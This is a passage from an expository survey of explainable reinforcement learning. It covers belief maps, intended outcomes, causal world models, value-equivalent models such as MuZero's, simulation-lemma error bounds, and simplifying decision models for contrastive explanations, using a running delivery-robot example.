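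That guarantee does not hold for deep neural networks, which start from random numbers rather than zeros, so the first step of the induction fails. A network also uses the same parameters for many states, so an update meant for one state changes the others. Yau and colleagues obtained reasonable-looking maps from deep networks, but they warn that such a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. Their method also works best when there are few enough states to draw.

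Researchers still explain actions by expected futures, often with newer techniques. Saulières, surveying work up to 2024, found that most such methods present future states or features of them. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) instead splits a value according to when the agent expects each reward, and reports that deep agents trained on Atari games can be retrained to do this with little loss of performance. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo, Inam and colleagues (2025) explain each action through a sequence of expected outcomes, which also restores the timing that a single value hides.

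### Intended outcomes and side effects

Yau and colleagues call the contents of a belief map the agent's intended outcomes, but a map includes everything the agent expects. If the robot's wheels leave marks on the ramp and its model has a state for them, the map will include them. Removing every unrewarded event would not solve this, because it would also remove necessary steps, such as reaching the upper state in the two-step problem.

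*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose the lift were also guaranteed to deliver the parcel in 5.5 minutes. The lift would then be as good as the ramp, so the robot intended the 5.5-minute delivery. Guaranteeing that the lift would also leave wheel marks would not make it more attractive, so the marks are a side effect, even though the robot foresaw them.

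The definition counts useful steps as intended. A coffee robot intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if it were sure to have them anyway. When several reasons are needed together, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good. Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternative. Getting the parcel upstairs is a reason to take the ramp rather than stay put, but not rather than take the lift, which also gets it upstairs.

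Applying the definition directly requires a causal model of what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the far end. When researchers placed the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin could not by itself explain why it ran there.

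The two versions provably agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. For other systems, the behavioural version can give the wrong answer. For example, the language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make the explosive. The added sentence was meant only to fix what the user knew, but it probably also made the request look more dangerous, which led GPT-4 to refuse.

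### Chains of cause and effect

A belief map lists expected events without showing how one leads to another. In 2020 Prashan Madumal and colleagues introduced the "action influence model", which shows, for each action, which variables in the environment affect which others. An explanation can follow these links from an action to a reward. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined this model with decision trees. Both methods needed a finite set of actions, and experts had to supply the links in advance.

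In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the causal links from the agent's experience. They draw a link from one variable to another if the first helps to predict the second at the next step once all the other current variables are known. They then train a small network to predict each variable from its direct causes, with weights that depend on the action. To explain an action, they simulate the most likely next few steps and trace every path from the action to a reward.

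One of Yu and colleagues' agents played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, earning a point for each marine it produced. The chain for building a supply depot showed that depots make it possible to build barracks, that barracks produce marines, and that more depots allow more marines. The chain had no link from workers to money because the agent's model had none, although in the game more workers bring in more money. They think the agent had not built enough workers during training for the link to show up in its data.

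Yu and colleagues are partly right that explanations are more faithful when the same model both trains the agent and explains it. The StarCraft agent practised on experience that the causal model had simulated, so the model helped to form its policy. But the policy is a separate neural network, and the agent acts on that network's output without consulting the causal links. For a lunar lander, the researchers fitted the causal model to 150,000 recorded steps from an agent that had already finished training, so the model played no part in forming the policy it was meant to explain.

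The method also needs someone to choose the variables. The StarCraft interface supplied hundreds, and Yu and colleagues reduced them to six.

### Running the choice again

If an explainer has a simulator and the agent's policy, it can change something and see whether the agent still makes the same choice. With the delivery robot, it could lower the chance of a slow ride in small steps and find that the robot's choice changes near 0.075, without seeing the formula.

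*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that answers questions about simulated traffic by having a language model choose which changes to try. The language model can add or remove a vehicle, make one behave differently from a given moment, or ask what a vehicle was doing. It reads the results, drafts an explanation and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. According to the 2025 version of the paper, most current simulators with a trained policy would work, as long as the explainer can force an agent to take particular actions.

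In one scenario, a car moves into the left lane because another car has cut in front of it and is slowing to turn. Asked to explain this without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly said that the other car had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, it correctly said that the first car had changed lanes to avoid slowing down. When the explainer removes the other car and the first one stays in its lane, that is good evidence that the other car caused the lane change, because the simulated cars run their actual planning programs, though the language model still has to report the result correctly.

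Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with five language models, using a sixth as the judge. Correctness scores rose by 0.23 to 0.64 on a five-point scale. The judge's ability to predict a car's goal from the explanation improved for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Its predictions of the car's next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

These gains are probably overstated. For each question, the researchers reported the AXIS explanation from the round the judge scored highest, while the language model working alone had only one attempt. The gains in correctness are also not much larger than the standard errors, which range from about 0.2 to 0.35, and no human participants rated the explanations.

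AXIS uses reward decomposition too. Gyevnár and colleagues always gave the language model the separate reward components, which they considered essential for explaining a car's goals. The system did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle from view. The language models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, and never queried the simulator about what would happen if one wasn't.

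## When the agent's model leaves part of the world out

Workmen closed the ramp this morning, but the delivery robot's model still lists it as open, so the robot sets off for it as usual. When a visitor asks why it isn't taking the lift, it replies that the ramp takes 5.5 minutes and the lift averages 6. This explanation is faithful, because those figures did produce the choice, but it is wrong about the building, because a barrier now blocks the ramp.

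Explanations drawn from the robot's own values would not reveal the mistake. Reward bars would show a gain on time, and a belief map would show the robot arriving upstairs. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) compute a robot's explanations entirely from its learned model of what actions lead to. The robot uses the model to find the steps on its route that would be hard to avoid. It simulates a few random moves from a state, then its normal policy, and counts how often it returns to that state. If a questioner proposes another sequence of actions, the robot simulates that too and names the first of these steps that the sequence would miss.

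Sakai and colleagues note that the method is limited to the knowledge in the MDP. It also assumes that the questioner is mistaken whenever their prediction of where an action leads differs from the model's. It would therefore treat a visitor who had just walked past the barrier as mistaken, even if the visitor was right and the model had left the barrier out.

### Gaps the robot can report

Suppose the designer adds a variable for whether the ramp is open, which the robot cannot observe from where it starts. The model gives a probability c that the ramp is closed. In that case the robot wastes 2 minutes going there and back, then takes the lift, for an average of 8 minutes. Choosing the ramp now takes

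5.5(1 − c) + 8c = 5.5 + 2.5c

minutes on average, which beats the lift as long as c is below 0.2. The robot can tell the visitor that it is assuming the ramp is open, that it hasn't checked, and that it would switch if the chance of a closure were above one in five. It may still be heading for a barrier, but the visitor now knows which fact to correct.

An agent that learns from experience can also report how little experience it has. The simplest method in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts how often an action led to each next state and divides by the number of times the agent tried the action. If the agent has never tried the action, it needs a default. An algorithm called R-MAX assigns the highest possible reward to any action the agent has tried too few times, which encourages the agent to find out more. Someone who read that value as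 a forecast would conclude that the robot expects a high reward from taking the lift, when it has hardly used the lift. Reporting the count along with the value would prevent this mistake.

Counts don't help if the model has no variable for closures. A thousand successful trips make the 5.5-minute estimate look very reliable, but the model can't represent that today is different. A designer could have the robot add that its model may be incomplete, but that would be equally true every day and wouldn't direct anyone's attention to the ramp. The robot can learn that something is missing only when a prediction fails, in this case when it is still downstairs after its model predicted it would be upstairs. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling for systems that respond to repeated failures by revising the model itself, instead of making another plan with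 the old one.

### Models that leave things out by design

The closure was left out by accident, but designers also omit things deliberately, because a model of everything would be impossible to learn. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a model can omit without making the agent's choices worse.

They start from the one-step calculation behind values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, let

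T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

be the average of the next reward plus the discounted number for the next state. A model is "value equivalent" to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answers in both. It is "properly" value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state.

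A model in which the lift always takes exactly 6 minutes would be properly value equivalent to the delivery robot's building, because every policy would have the same value in both. The model would be good enough for choosing a route, but a robot using it to answer the visitor's questions could not mention the slow rides or work out what would happen if engineers made them rarer.

Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), the best policy in the model is also best in the environment. Such a model can still be wrong about anything that doesn't affect values, such as the colour of the lift doors, so a statement about the doors based on it could be false. The guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is left out. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and lead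 the agent to choose a worse one.

DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model that leaves part of the world out. One neural network turns the current observation into a latent state. A second predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and an action. A third predicts a policy and a value from each latent state. MuZero chooses a move by using these networks to search a tree of possible action sequences.

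During training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model through the same actions. At each step, it adjusts the networks to reduce three errors:

- the difference between the predicted reward and the reward it received;
- the difference between the predicted policy and how often its search tried each action;
- the difference between the predicted value and a target made from the rewards that followed and the search's estimate of the rest.

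MuZero's training does not compare a predicted state with the next observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a model can be bad at reconstructing pixels and still be good for making decisions, while a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses something that affects reward. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. This makes the training objective suitable, but it does not show that the trained model achieves proper value equivalence.

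### Testing MuZero's model on actions it rarely takes

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. To measure the model's error for a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards the sequence would really bring with the rewards the model predicted:

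error = |Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ u_k|

where r_k is the real reward at step k, u_k is the predicted one, and k runs from 0 to h − 1.

The first test evaluated the model on the agent's own policy, averaging over the sequences the agent would choose. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon increased to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its training data.

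The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, the model made larger errors on less likely sequences. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' behavior varied less. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

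MuZero's learned policy normally prevents much of this trouble by directing the search towards actions to which it already gives high probability, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and only partly worked in Cart Pole. They warn against extending their conclusions to systems with additional training objectives. All three games were also deterministic and fully visible to the agent.

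These results matter for explanation because contrastive questions are about an action the agent did not take. When a MuZero-like agent reports that its move scored higher than the foil, the foil's score is probably less reliable than the move's. A bound from Luo and colleagues is consistent with this. It has one term for the model's errors on the data the agent gathered and another for how far the evaluated policy departs from the policy that gathered the data. More data from the same policy can reduce only the first term.

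The error can also perpetuate itself. A robot that wrongly believes the lift is slow will avoid it, and so won't take the rides that would correct the belief.

A visitor may ask about a foil the agent knows well, such as its second choice, which it might have tried thousands of times while learning. He and colleagues also tested sequences of actions, not questions from people, so we still don't know how often real questions concern badly modelled actions. An explainer could at least report how often the agent has taken the foil.

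### What is inside MuZero's states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) gave MuZero a decoder network that tries to turn its latent states back into pictures of the game. They trained versions for small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. For familiar positions in the board games, the decoded stones were mostly accurate. In Breakout, the decoder often lost the ball, but this doesn't prove the ball was missing from the latent state, because the decoder may have failed to recover it.

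The pictures became blurrier as the model predicted further ahead, especially in the Atari games. In Gomoku, the search tree contained impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after a win. The decoder produced blurry boards for these positions, which suggests that they were unfamiliar to MuZero.

MuZero plays well anyway, partly because its search averages many values. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so their average over a long sequence was much more accurate than the individual values. In Gomoku, the values also stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Deeper searches improved play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

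Averaging makes it risky to explain a move through a single line from the search tree. An explanation like "I expected you to reply here, and then I would have won" may describe a sequence that contributed to the choice but that the model predicted badly, or that the rules don't allow. The decoded pictures may also show more of the scene than a standard MuZero holds. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system, which may have encouraged MuZero to keep visual information that it would otherwise have dropped, although the decoder made no clear difference to how well MuZero played.

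### How large an error in value can be

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a model's values can be from the true ones. It assumes that the model and the world share the same states and actions, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, found by adding up the absolute differences over all next states. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the value V of any policy in the world and its value V̂ in the model satisfy

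|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

1/(1 − γ) acts as the number of steps that matter. A reward error can recur at every step, which gives the first term. A transition error can also recur at every step, and each time it may put the agent in the wrong state and so affect the rewards at all later steps, which is why 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the second term. The 2 appears because ε_T counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it was wrongly added.

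Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exactly right, and the model misplaces one percentage point of probability at each step, so that ε_T is 0.02. No value can exceed 100, and the lemma allows an error of 99, which is almost no guarantee at all. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overcounts, because it can end up misplacing more than all of the probability. Their replacement is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

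which gives about 50 in the same case.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also shows that an error this large can occur. For example, a state might pay 1 at every step forever, while the model gives the agent a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing. The true value is 100, but the model's value is about 50. Because no tighter bound is possible, the paper concludes that improvements must come from training models differently.

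Errors build up less in shorter tasks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that splits the total error into the errors made at each step. The delivery robot's choice has one step, so its error is easy to calculate. If the robot's estimate of the chance of a slow ride is off by 0.015, its average time for the lift is off by 20 × 0.015, or 0.3 minutes.

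### When half a minute is not enough

The robot prefers the ramp because its average time is 0.5 minutes shorter than the lift's. If each average may be wrong by up to 0.3 minutes in either direction, the ramp could really take 5.8 minutes and the lift 5.7, so the robot has not established that the ramp is quicker. When each estimate may be off by up to e, the difference between them has to be more than 2e to show which route is quicker, and here 2e is 0.6 minutes. If the possible error were 0.2 minutes, the 0.5-minute difference would be large enough.

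A robot that always takes the ramp collects no data on lift times. Even a robot that takes the lift would need about 400 rides before the standard error of its average fell to 0.3 minutes, because a few rides are so slow. The true average could still easily be more than 0.3 minutes from the robot's estimate.

But failing this margin test doesn't make the ramp a bad choice, because even with both errors at their worst, the lift would be only 0.1 minutes (six seconds) quicker. Lobel and Parr derive a similar limit for whole policies, showing that an agent that follows the best policy in its model loses at most twice the largest error in a policy's value. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) show that there is also a limit to how much an agent can lose by always picking the highest-valued action if its estimates of the optimal values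 are only slightly wrong.

So the robot can reasonably take the ramp, but it shouldn't tell the visitor that the ramp is quicker. It could say that it estimates the ramp to be half a minute quicker, but that the lift might be up to six seconds faster.

The test is too strict if the two estimates share an error. If both routes begin with the same badly measured corridor, correcting its length changes both times equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The test can also be far too lenient, because the figure of 0.3 has to be estimated and may be too low. Luo and colleagues point out that the largest error over all states and actions, which the simulation lemma requires, is hard to measure in practice. If the robot bases its margin of error on past trips, it assumes that today will resemble them. When the ramp is closed, its model still gives a probability of 1 to arriving upstairs, but the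 true probability is 0.

### Good predictions and an impossible map

Comparing errors with margins assumes that the agent has a consistent model whose figures may be slightly off. Some networks predict very well but show no obvious sign of such a model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys, each with a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks' predicted next turns were almost always legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

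Legal moves are weaker evidence of an accurate world model than they seem. The researchers imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

A better test uses two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones for each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and another trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the second network's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed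 from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's, was much more accurate.

The shortest-route network also performed badly with detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. An explanation of one of this network's valid routes might describe a street plan that the network could not rely on after a single unexpected turn.

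Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found something similar with planets. Their transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them, but the search returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In the board game Othello, networks that had to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong one that still had the right set of legal moves. Like a value-equivalent model, these networks had kept roughly the information their original task required.

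*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the earlier network's failure with planets came largely from how it was set up. That network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the network more robust to its own errors. When their transformer had a long record of past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued it. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. "The planet is following an ellipse" would therefore be a faithful explanation of the prediction made from the long record, while "gravity is pulling it inwards" would be closer to the truth when the model had only recent positions.

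The taxi results are also less simple than they first seemed. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random wanderings. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the network's activity at least nine times in ten. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activity in 200 test cases to represent a different intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct move from the new location 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted random intersections.

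Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to the network losing track of which intersection it is at. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual journeys the signal for the current one can become too weak to stand out. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. An engineer who blamed such a turn on a false belief about the streets would misdiagnose the fault.

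Strengthening the location signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. It raised the score for treating equivalent routes alike only from 0.52 to 0.69, so lost location may be only part of the problem. The network trained on shortest routes was the better of the two at finding the shortest way across Manhattan, but the researchers could reliably read the location from it at only 12.7 per cent of intersections, so it had much less of a map with which to explain its routes.

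## Simplifying a model without making it say something false

An agent's decision model can be accurate but too complicated for a listener to use. The explanation then has to leave something out, which can make it false. For instance, if it leaves out the 24-minute rides, the delivery robot's lift looks quicker than the ramp.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, describe a way to simplify models that rules out one kind of falsehood. In their main example, an owner asks a robot chef for a cake, the robot says it can't bake one, and the owner asks why. The robot concluded this because its planner, which handles both the recipe and the arm movements, found no plan. But the task would be impossible even if the robot never slipped and could move freely, because it has no whisk to mix the batter. So the robot shows the owner a small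 model with a mixing step that requires a whisk, and describes an imaginary attempt that stops at that step.

### From a question to a bound

Sreedharan and colleagues treat every question as contrastive. A query consists of the policy the agent chose and a set of foil policies. The question "Why can't you bake a cake?" doesn't specify a foil, so the set contains every possible policy, and the robot has to explain why none of them works.

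To do this, the agent needs an "explanatory criterion", a bound that its own choice satisfies and the foils would have to break to be preferable. The decision model is an MDP with a goal and no negative costs. It ranks policies by their chance of reaching the goal, then by their expected cost. There are three kinds of criterion:

- no policy can reach the goal;
- no policy reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold;
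- no policy has an expected cost below some threshold.

The cake example needs the first kind. To answer "why not the lift?", the delivery robot would consider only policies that take the lift and show that none averages less than the ramp's 5.5 minutes.

In principle, the user could check a criterion against the full model. Sreedharan and colleagues write Comp(M, κ) for the time someone takes to work out whether criterion κ holds in model M, which is infinite if they can't do it. They call a difference in this time between the user and the system an "inferential capability gap". *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, distinguishes this gap from a difference in knowledge. A user may know all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

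The agent therefore looks for a transformation of its model that lets the user check the same criterion with less effort. It gives the user the criterion, the simplified model and a "witness", which is extra information showing why the criterion holds. The chef's imaginary attempt is a witness. Another might be an example of a kitchen where the robot could bake a cake.

A witness can also be a proof, but complete proofs are usually hard to read. Chakraborti and colleagues mention formal certificates that a planning problem has no solution. These help designers find faults but are too complicated for ordinary users. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) instead points to a subgoal that the agent must reach but cannot, as the chef does with the batter.

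### Why optimistic models give true bounds

A transformation is sound for a criterion if, whenever the criterion holds in the simplified model, it also holds in the original. It is universally sound if it is sound for every criterion. A criterion such as a bound may still hold in the original but fail in the simplified model. The agent then cannot use that model for its explanation and has to put some detail back.

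Simplifications that only make a task easier are universally sound. Let J\* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the original model and J′ the lowest in the simplified one. Making the task easier cannot raise the lowest cost, so J′ ≤ J\*. If no policy in the simplified model costs less than X, then

X ≤ J′ ≤ J\*

and no policy in the original costs less than X either. The same argument works for the highest chance of success, P\* in the original and P′ in the simplified model. Making the task easier cannot lower it, so if P′ is at most X, P\* is too. People reason like this when they say that they couldn't catch a train even if the roads were empty.

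The guarantee covers only limits on what the agent can achieve. An optimistic model may lead users to believe wrongly that mixing always produces batter, or that a journey takes no longer than it would with perfect luck. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that universal soundness keeps users from placing unwarranted trust in the system, but it protects them only from false claims that something is impossible or too costly, not from overestimating what the agent can do. They also require the agent to tell the user that the model is a simplification and, where possible, how it differs from the original, which should reduce the risk of overestimation.

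The definition also allows a replacement model to contain invented facts. The robot chef's chance of making a cake is zero, and if every action takes time and the robot can never finish, its expected cost is infinite. Any limit that a replacement model implied would therefore be true of the original, so a model in which the robot can't bake because it has no arms would count as universally sound. Sreedharan and colleagues want to exclude such lies, but they thought requiring the two models to share states or actions was too restrictive. In practice, their transformations exclude these lies by only removing or loosening parts of the real model.

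### Four ways to simplify

The models in this work describe a state by listing the facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true or false.

The agent can drop a fact from the whole model. Any action that required the fact then no longer requires it. If two outcomes of an action differed only in that fact, they merge into one with their combined probability and the lower of their costs. In the chef's model, mixing produces batter with probability 0.5, batter with bubbles with probability 0.25, and no batter with probability 0.25. Without the fact about bubbles, mixing produces batter with probability 0.75.

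Determinization turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that always has that outcome, so the planner can choose for the mixing to succeed. Any run of events that could have reached the goal in the original model is now a plan the agent can follow. A policy's average cost can't be lower than the cost of its lowest-cost run, so the lowest-cost plan costs no more than the best policy did. Because the goal is now either certain or impossible, the model can show that a cake is impossible but not that its chance is at most, say, 60 per cent.

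The agent can also replace the goal with a "landmark", a fact that must become true at some point on every successful path. Having batter is a landmark for baking a cake. Making the batter is at least as likely to succeed as baking the cake and takes no more effort, so if the agent can't make the batter, it can't bake the cake either.

Finally, the agent can keep only the part of the model that matters to the question, which Sreedharan and colleagues call local approximation. The chef's model includes an industrial mixer that works only in a cake factory. The robot is in a house, so it can never use the mixer and can leave it out of the simplified model. Removing actions needs more care than removing facts, because it can make a task look harder. If the delivery robot left out the ramp, its simplified model would falsely imply that no route averages less than 6 minutes. Sreedharan and colleagues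 therefore remove only actions and facts that would stay out of reach even if the agent could choose every outcome and every fact stayed true once it became true.

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) point out a similar problem in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*. Some planning languages let an action require that a fact be false. If a robot may cross a floor only when it isn't wet, deleting the effect that dries the floor would leave the robot unable to cross a wet one. So leaving something out of a model doesn't always make the task easier.

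### The search for the simplest model

Trying every combination of simplifications would take too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and the agent has to solve a planning problem to test each one. Sreedharan and colleagues start with a model containing only the facts in the goal. Their program adds other facts back until the criterion holds. Among the models with the fewest facts, it picks the one that seems easiest to check. It then tries determinization, a landmark and local approximation in turn, keeping each change if the criterion still holds. Local approximation comes last because a nearer goal lets the program remove more.

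They tested the search on 63 problems from seven planning domains. On average, the simplified problems were smaller in every domain, and a standard solver finished them faster in six. But the search could be very slow. In the Zenotravel domain, simplification cut the average solving time from 534 seconds to 1.3, but finding the simplified model took more than three hours. In one version of a block-stacking puzzle, nearly two hours of searching saved 0.15 seconds of solving. Such long searches may be worthwhile if they save a person effort, but they are too slow for a conversation with a robot.

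### The stairs and the lift

Suppose the delivery robot's designer kept the stairs in the model as an action that requires the ability to climb. To answer "why not the stairs?", the robot has to show that no policy restricted to the stairs gets the parcel up. It can ignore its battery and assume that every action has its best possible outcome, because it still can't climb. But the search has to keep the climbing requirement, since without it the stairs would become usable and the criterion would fail.

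The robot's answer about the lift doesn't hold under the same simplifications. In the full model, the lift takes 6 minutes on average and the ramp takes 5.5. Determinization turns the lift into two actions, one that takes 4 minutes and one that takes 24, and the planner picks the first. Dropping facts can cause the same problem. If the model uses a fact such as "the lift broke down" to separate slow rides from quick ones, removing it merges them into a ride that always takes 4 minutes. Either way, the lift now looks faster than the ramp, so the simplified model can't support the robot's answer. To support it, the robot has to keep the breakdowns and their probability in the model.

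It could leave them out for a different question, such as why the parcel can't arrive in 3 minutes. The optimistic model is enough to answer that, because the lift takes 4 minutes even when nothing goes wrong, and the ramp takes 5.5.

The value-equivalent model in which the lift always takes 6 minutes is also sound, and it supports choosing the ramp. But a listener who relied on it and later sent something urgent by lift would have a one in ten chance of waiting 24 minutes.

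An optimistic simplification can remove the difference between two plans that a user wants explained, and Krarup and colleagues use this to find causes of the difference. They remove details from a planning problem until the agent's plan and the user's alternative are equally good, and treat what they removed as a cause. In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and cereal. A refrigerated truck can use the short route and finish in 25 minutes, but an unrefrigerated one has to deliver the meat first and takes 35, because the meat spoils after 22 minutes. If the meat never spoiled, both trucks would take 25 minutes, so spoilage explains the 10-minute difference.

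Their method is for plans without chance, but the same reasoning works for the lift. If the lift never broke down, the robot's best time would be 4 minutes, whether or not someone insisted on using it. The gap disappears, so breakdowns are the cause. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, prefer changes that close the gap without altering the quality of the original plan. Removing breakdowns fails that test because it cuts the robot's best time from 5.5 minutes to 4. Shortening slow rides to 19 minutes would pass, since the lift and the ramp tie at that point.

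### How people used the simplified models

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether simplification helps people by assigning 180 participants to six groups of 30. Everyone read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a trip to catch a flight can't be done in an hour, and the system replies with a model and a sample journey. One group saw a model with all four simplifications, four groups saw a model with one of them missing, and the last group saw the full model.

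The most simplified model ends at the airport terminal and assumes the traveller has perfect luck with trains. Walking to the station takes 15 minutes, catching a train 25, riding the express 50 and taking a shuttle 15. That makes 105 minutes, so the traveller can't get there in an hour. A taxi to the shuttle stop would take only 15 minutes, but it would use up the cash voucher the traveller needs for the shuttle. If the model left out the voucher, the traveller could reach the terminal by taxi and shuttle in 30 minutes, and the explanation would no longer hold.

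Participants then had to pick one of five options for speeding up the trip, two of which were correct. The researchers excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a question that checked whether they had read the instructions. The average times cover only people who answered correctly.

| Model shown | Length of explanation (characters) | People included | Correct | Satisfied | Average time (seconds) |
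|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 85% | 237.59 |
| Without determinization | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 81% | 281.45 |
| Without local approximation | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 81% | 369.65 |
| Without the landmark | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 67% | 249.06 |
| Without dropping facts | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 67% | 299.60 |
| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 90% | 393.78 |

People who saw all the simplifications were much faster than those who saw the full model (p = 0.00042), but not clearly more accurate. Among included participants, 81 per cent answered correctly with the simplifications and 86 per cent with the full model, although Sreedharan and colleagues describe the fall from 22 correct answers to 18 as drastic. If the three people excluded from the simplified group and the nine excluded from the full-model group count as failures, the shares become 73 and 60 per cent. That favours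 simplification, but the groups are too small to establish a difference.

Part of the time saved was probably reading time. The full explanation was about 3,100 characters longer, which would take most people around two minutes to read, and the groups differed by a little over two and a half minutes. But length can't explain all of the difference. People whose model still contained unneeded actions took longer than those whose model still contained every fact, although they had less to read. Leaving out the landmark barely affected the average time, but the group without it had the lowest share of correct answers. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it was hard to reason about a journey that continued until boarding the plane.

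The satisfaction column gives the share of people who said the answer satisfied them, but doesn't measure whether they understood it. The full model scored highest, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest its length may have impressed people. But the difference is between 19 of 21 people and 23 of 27, which could easily be chance. The reported results also don't show whether the simplified model left anyone with false beliefs, such as that the trains always run smoothly.

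### Solver effort and human effort

The framework defines a simpler model as one that a person can check more quickly, but nobody knows how to calculate that time. Sreedharan and colleagues instead use the time a computer solver takes and the size of the model. These two measures can move in opposite directions. In a driving domain, simplification cut the average problem size from 422 to 51 but raised the solving time from 0.06 to 0.13 seconds.

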